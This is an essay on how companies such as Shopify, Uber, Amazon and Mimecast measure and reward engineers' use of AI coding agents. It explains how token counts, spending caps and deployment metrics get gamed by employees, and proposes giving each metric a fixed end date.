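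One proposed test compares how closely a measure follows the real goal before and after rewards depend on it. Suppose teams that merged ten more changes a month than average also resolved four more customer requests. A year after the company ties bonuses to merged changes, the same ten extra changes go with only one more request. The count is now a much weaker sign of requests resolved, even if it has doubled. A manager can run this test only with figures from before the bonus, so it helps to record a metric for a few months before rewarding it. New tools can also weaken the link, and comparing the results with those of a department without the bonus would help separate the two causes.

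### The ratchet effect

Firms also revise targets because people have met them. If a firm raises the target for everyone who beats it, people have a reason not to beat it. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models this problem with a worker who knows how easy the job is and a firm that doesn't. A good result reveals that the job is easy, and the firm then demands more for the same pay. Both sides could gain if the firm promised to ignore what it learned, but the worker has no reason to believe the promise. The firm can try to offset this with a large reward at the start, but a less capable worker may then strain to earn it once and quit before the harder target takes effect. The firm may therefore end up with modest results from nearly everyone.

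Suppose an engineer can merge up to 30 changes a quarter. The target starts at 20, and the firm pays $1,000 for reaching it and another $100 for each change above it. After each quarter, the firm raises the target to the most changes the engineer has ever merged in a quarter.

| The engineer's plan | Changes in each quarter | Total changes | Bonus for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at full pace | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 120 | $5,000 |
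| Hold back | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | $4,000 |
| Hold back until the last quarter | 20, 20, 20, 30 | 90 | $5,000 |

Working at full pace all year produces 40 more changes than holding back and pays only $1,000 more, or $25 per change instead of the advertised $100. If the engineer would want at least $40 for the time and tiredness of each change above 20, the extra work isn't worth it. With the target fixed at 20 all year, the same 40 changes would pay $4,000 and the engineer would gladly do them. The last plan is best for somebody who expects to move to another team in January and won't have to meet the new target.

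In the 1940s, the sociologist Donald Roy operated a drill in an American machine shop that paid by the piece. His colleagues warned him not to turn in more than $1.25 worth of work an hour, because they expected management to cut the rate for any job that paid better.

Coding agents give engineers much larger time savings to hide. Someone who finds a way to do a week's work in two days can report it and get a higher target, or keep quiet and have an easier week. If they keep quiet, the manager sees an unchanged count and may conclude that the agent doesn't help.

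Budgets can produce the same problem in reverse. If a division that spends only $60,000 of its $100,000 AI budget will have next year's budget cut to $60,000, its head has a reason to spend the remaining $40,000 on doubtful uses before the year ends.

So a firm should correct a metric's definition as soon as people find a way to game it, but it should not rush to raise a target because people are meeting it. One workable rule is to keep the target fixed until a date announced in advance. The firm can then base the next target on something other than each engineer's own record, such as the results a trial group got with a new agent.

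### Asking the heaviest users at Shopify

Shopify built a token leaderboard in 2025 and openly celebrated the people at the top. It has since renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The new name probably changes little by itself, since each person's spending still appears on the dashboard and on their internal profile.

Two other practices look more useful. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, asks the top spenders what they are using the tokens for, which would make pointless use embarrassing. He also told Gergely that he learns more from seeing who has the highest cost per token than who spent the most in total, because engineers with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work. That makes some sense, because an agent that rereads the same stored files all night uses very cheap tokens.

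Shopify also has "circuit breakers" that can cut off someone's access at once if their spending jumps within a day. The person can renew access if the jump was deliberate. The breakers have caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems.

A daily spending breaker stops a runaway agent sooner than a monthly limit does. If an agent gets stuck at 6 p.m. on a Friday and spends $40 an hour until someone notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, it costs $2,520 without a limit. A monthly cap of $1,500 that the engineer hasn't touched yet would stop it after 37.5 hours, and a daily breaker set at $300 would stop it after 7.5 hours. A breaker won't catch an engineer who steadily pads usage at $60 a day, so someone still has to ask what the spending is for.

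This account comes from the executive who runs the system and includes no figures. Shopify has also had problems. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing and tells engineers to use their judgment*, reports that chief executive Toby Lütke complained in September about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. Asking about high spending won't necessarily uncover these, because a long, careless email costs very little to generate.

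Heavy users can also be worth the money. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, cites data from the analytics firm Jellyfish in which the developers who used AI most were twice as productive and used ten times the resources. If an engineer costs $16,000 a month and a light user spends $200 on tokens, the light user costs $16,200 for one unit of work. The heavy user spends $2,000 on tokens and produces two units for $18,000, or $9,000 each. The heavy user's work is cheaper per unit until the light user's token bill reaches $2,000 and the heavy user's reaches $20,000. This assumes that Jellyfish's measure of productivity reflects useful work and that the tokens caused the difference. A manager can check these assumptions only by looking at what the heavy users made.

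### Uber's spending cap

Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025. According to Fortune (2026), it encouraged AI use with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by their total use, and it used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Huxiu's Chinese report *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026) puts the usual monthly cost at $500 to $2,000 per engineer. It also says that 95% of engineers used AI coding tools every month and that AI generated 70% of the code they committed.

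Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said the spending was harder to justify without "a direct line" to useful features the company shipped. His complaint about the evidence is fair, but it doesn't mean that the money was wasted. As Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) points out, the overrun shows only that costs exceeded the forecast. Agents improved a great deal around the time Uber would have been setting its budget.

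Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June. The limit covers only coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T were capping employees' AI use at around the same time.

By Huxiu's figures, the cap is fairly loose. An engineer can spend $2,000 a month and stay within it by spending $1,200 on one tool and $800 on another. If all of Uber's roughly 6,000 engineers spent $1,500 on a single tool, the company would pay $9 million a month, 50% more than Huxiu's rough estimate of $6 million before the cap. So the cap does little to control the total, but it protects Uber against extreme cases. Osmonbekov cites a report of an unnamed company that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month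 because it hadn't limited employees' use.

A monthly spending cap may stop the wrong engineers. Suppose an engineer has spent $1,400 by the 20th and wants an agent to update 300 old tests. The run would cost $250, which would put the engineer over the cap, but it would save ten hours of work worth $1,000. Waiting until the 1st delays the work, and doing it by hand costs the firm $750 more than using the agent. Meanwhile, a colleague who has spent $900 on idle prototypes can keep spending. *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026) reports that Uber lets staff see their own usage and apply for more in special cases, which reduces this risk. How much it helps depends on how long approval takes and whether asking looks bad.

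In August, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, described a different way to control AI costs. According to CFi.CN's *优步数月烧完2026 AI预算 CTO称Tokenmaxxing时代结束* (2026), Uber reused more stored text, changed the default models, picked more efficient ones and showed engineers their hourly AI cost as they worked. Four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools, yet total AI spending hadn't risen. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) gives a similar account.

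If spending stayed flat while users quadrupled, the average user cost 75% less. Some of that drop probably came from a change in who the users were, since nearly all engineers already had coding tools in the spring and many of the new users may have been other staff with lighter needs. The cap was also in force. Still, better caching and cheaper default models lower the price of all use, good or bad, without making anyone put off useful work until next month. These savings don't show whether Uber's customers got anything more from the spending.

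### Amazon's count of deployments

After closing its token leaderboard, Amazon adopted a metric called "normalized deployments". A deployment is the release of a change into a running system. *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* (Miami Herald) describes the metric as AI-assisted code that ships, while *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. The two articles differ on whether the metric counts code or people, and neither explains what "normalized" means.

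Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* explains why the company's researchers like deployments as a metric. Getting software to a customer takes many steps that vary and keep changing, especially now that AI is altering the work. Trying to cost each step separately would probably fail, so the researchers prefer to measure the final output. Deployments suit Amazon because its software consists largely of separate services, each with its own team. For teams that share a central codebase, the researchers suggest counting commits that reach customers instead.

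Counting deployments is clearly better than counting tokens. An agent that runs all night adds nothing to the count unless somebody releases the result, and a careless release can break something that customers use. But a team can still raise its count by splitting one change into five releases, and dividing by the number of engineers wouldn't correct for that. Comparing each team with its own past would show a fivefold gain in the first year and none in the second, but the people responsible may already have been promoted by then.

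A metric that counts only AI-assisted code also keeps part of the old problem, because an engineer who could correct three lines by hand in a minute has a reason to make an agent do it. *When the Agent Games Your Metric* (2026) argues more broadly that deployment frequency can't measure an engineer's taste, and that the most important skill may be knowing when the agent is wrong. An engineer who uses that skill well will sometimes decide not to release anything.

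### "A finding, not a failing"

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and their managers and announced a new guideline for the engineer's role (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The engineering leaders who wrote the memo decided not to define good AI practice because they expected any definition to look out of date within a year. The guideline focuses on engineers' effects on customers, the business and their teams.

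The leaders write that judging people by long-term outcomes is best, but that these outcomes come late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends. Amazon has therefore sometimes used token counts, adoption rates, code changes and reviews instead. The leaders call these metrics "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters". Using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. The leaders think tokenmaxxing conflicts with Amazon's principle of frugality, and counting lines of code with its principle of inventing and simplifying.

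The leaders also write in the memo that if today's tools don't help with an engineer's work, that is "a finding, not a failing". They say such engineers should document the reasons, tell their colleagues and manager, and look for solutions. They add that an engineer who can explain where AI doesn't yet help is showing the judgement they want.

Amazon still uses the numbers, however. The leaders report that the flawed metrics correlate well with the results that matter, and they expect this to continue for some time. One reason they give, as Tilo quotes it, is that people who are "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics are falling behind". They think it's appropriate to use the metrics, with care, when thinking about one's career and the organisation's performance. They advise managers to look at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to understand why use is low, and at the 90th to check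 whether delivery has improved to match. Tilo notes that the memo doesn't make clear whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, writes in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." Neely expects engineers to decide for themselves which of these will shape their careers. If they decide that adoption matters more, they will share bad experiences with the tools privately, and senior managers will hear mostly good news.

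There is a good case for Amazon's approach. A manager who never looks at engineers who rarely use the tools can't learn where the tools fail, and an engineer who tried an agent once in 2025 may be missing something that now works well. Amazon also asks heavy users about their use. Its target is for just over 80% of developers to use AI each week, so nearly one in five can go without it in any given week. Amazon has also publicly admitted how poor its metrics are, which few companies have done.

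The weak point of looking at the 10th percentile is that about 20 engineers in a department of 200 will always be in the bottom tenth, even if everyone doubles their use. An engineer who maintains an old payment system might test an agent for two weeks and write up why it gets seven out of ten changes wrong. That engineer has done exactly what the memo asks, but will still be near the bottom next quarter. A new manager who sees the low figure without the write-up may take it for reluctance. For the engineer, running an agent in the background for an hour to raise the figure is much less trouble than explaining the same thing again.

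A company could largely fix this by recording the finding beside the figure and leaving that work out of the comparison for six months. It would then test the tool again, because models change quickly. This would give the engineer some protection and address Amazon's reasonable worry about people who gave up on the tool too early.

The claimed correlation also needs more support. Neither Tilo nor Osmonbekov reports a figure for it. Teams that took up AI early may work on newer systems, where agents help more. And if "falling behind" means falling behind in code changes, people who don't raise their output metrics fall behind almost by definition. Even a strong correlation could weaken once engineers read that the numbers matter for their careers. Courty and Marschke's test is designed to detect this change. The leaders rely on engineers' sense of ownership to prevent it, which will probably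 work less well during layoffs.

### Rewarding results at Mimecast

The cybersecurity company Mimecast includes AI in its performance reviews but gives no credit for how much people use it or how much time it saves them. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reports that bonuses depend partly on company-wide results. Tim Seamans, who leads the company's AI work, says these targets don't require AI but are almost impossible to reach without it. About half of employees have also set themselves a goal such as earning an AI skills certificate or learning to build a team of agents.

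Refusing to reward saved time is sensible, because people have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and a reward would encourage them to guess high. They may also not put the saved time to good use. Rogelberg cites a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline workers, in which 42% reported that AI saved them about a day a week. Two thirds had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half weren't spending it on other strategic projects. But an employee who gets no credit for a saved day, and might get a higher target, has good reason not to mention it.

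Mimecast still watches usage closely. AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and identify "champions" for praise on team calls. Employees who lack what Seamans calls an "AI-native mindset" would tend to get a lower rating. Managers may well treat the reports as background information, but employees who know about them could reasonably conclude that usage affects their rating.

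The certificates are also a proxy, although a fairly mild one. People who earn higher certificates get larger token allowances, so the company gives the most expensive access to people who have at least taken a course. Leaving an agent running overnight won't earn an engineer a certificate, although they can pass a course without changing how they work.

Colleen Aubrey, an executive at Amazon's cloud business AWS, goes further and argues that companies should stop inventing AI metrics and use the business metrics they already have (Kerravala, 2026, *AWS' Colleen Aubrey*). That would remove most reasons to inflate token use, but the difficulties described in Amazon's memo remain. If sales rise after a team redesigns a checkout page, neither the team nor the engineer who had the idea can easily show that they caused the rise. Business metrics are good for deciding whether to keep paying for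 the agents, but for promotions, somebody has to read the engineers' work and ask the people who depended on it.

### Giving a metric an end date

Metrics tend to outlast their purpose because keeping one takes no decision, while withdrawing one requires somebody to admit that it isn't working. A company can reverse this by writing down, before it introduces a metric, when it will stop using it. The entry below is for an imaginary department of 40 engineers that gets a new coding agent on 1 February 2027.

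| Item | What the department writes down |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get engineers to try the new agent on real work |
| Metric | How many of the 40 used it for at least one merged change this month, as a department total |
| What depends on it | Extra training if the number is low; nothing in pay or reviews |
| Owner | The head of developer tools, whose own bonus doesn't depend on adoption |
| Signs of gaming | Over 40% of use in the last five working days of the month; a jump in one-line changes; complaints from reviewers |
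| Checks | 15 March and 3 May |
| End date | 30 July, unless the owner makes a new case in writing |

The metric's purpose should be specific enough that people can tell when the department has achieved it. A goal like "become AI-native" has no clear end point, so it could be used to justify the metric forever. The metric's owner needs the authority to stop it without asking the person who proposed it. The owner also shouldn't benefit from a high number, because that would make them a poor judge of the metric.

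Agreeing on the signs of gaming in advance makes it harder to explain them away later. If use were spread evenly over 20 working days, the last five would account for 25% of it, so a 40% share is a reason to look. The metric's owner then reads ten of the changes and asks the engineers about them. If people are padding their use, the owner changes the definition or ends the metric early. The owner doesn't punish anyone for a weakness in the rule, because then nobody would report the next one.

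The department also promises not to raise the expected number before 30 July, so engineers lose nothing by showing how well the agent works. If it plans to replace the metric, it records the new one for two or three months before anything depends on it, to establish a baseline.

By 3 May, 34 of the 40 engineers have used the agent. Of the other six, two were on leave, and four maintain an old billing system and have written up why the agent keeps breaking it. The owner ends the metric that week, passes the write-up to the team that chooses the tools, and sets a date in November to try the agent on the billing system again with whatever model is current then.
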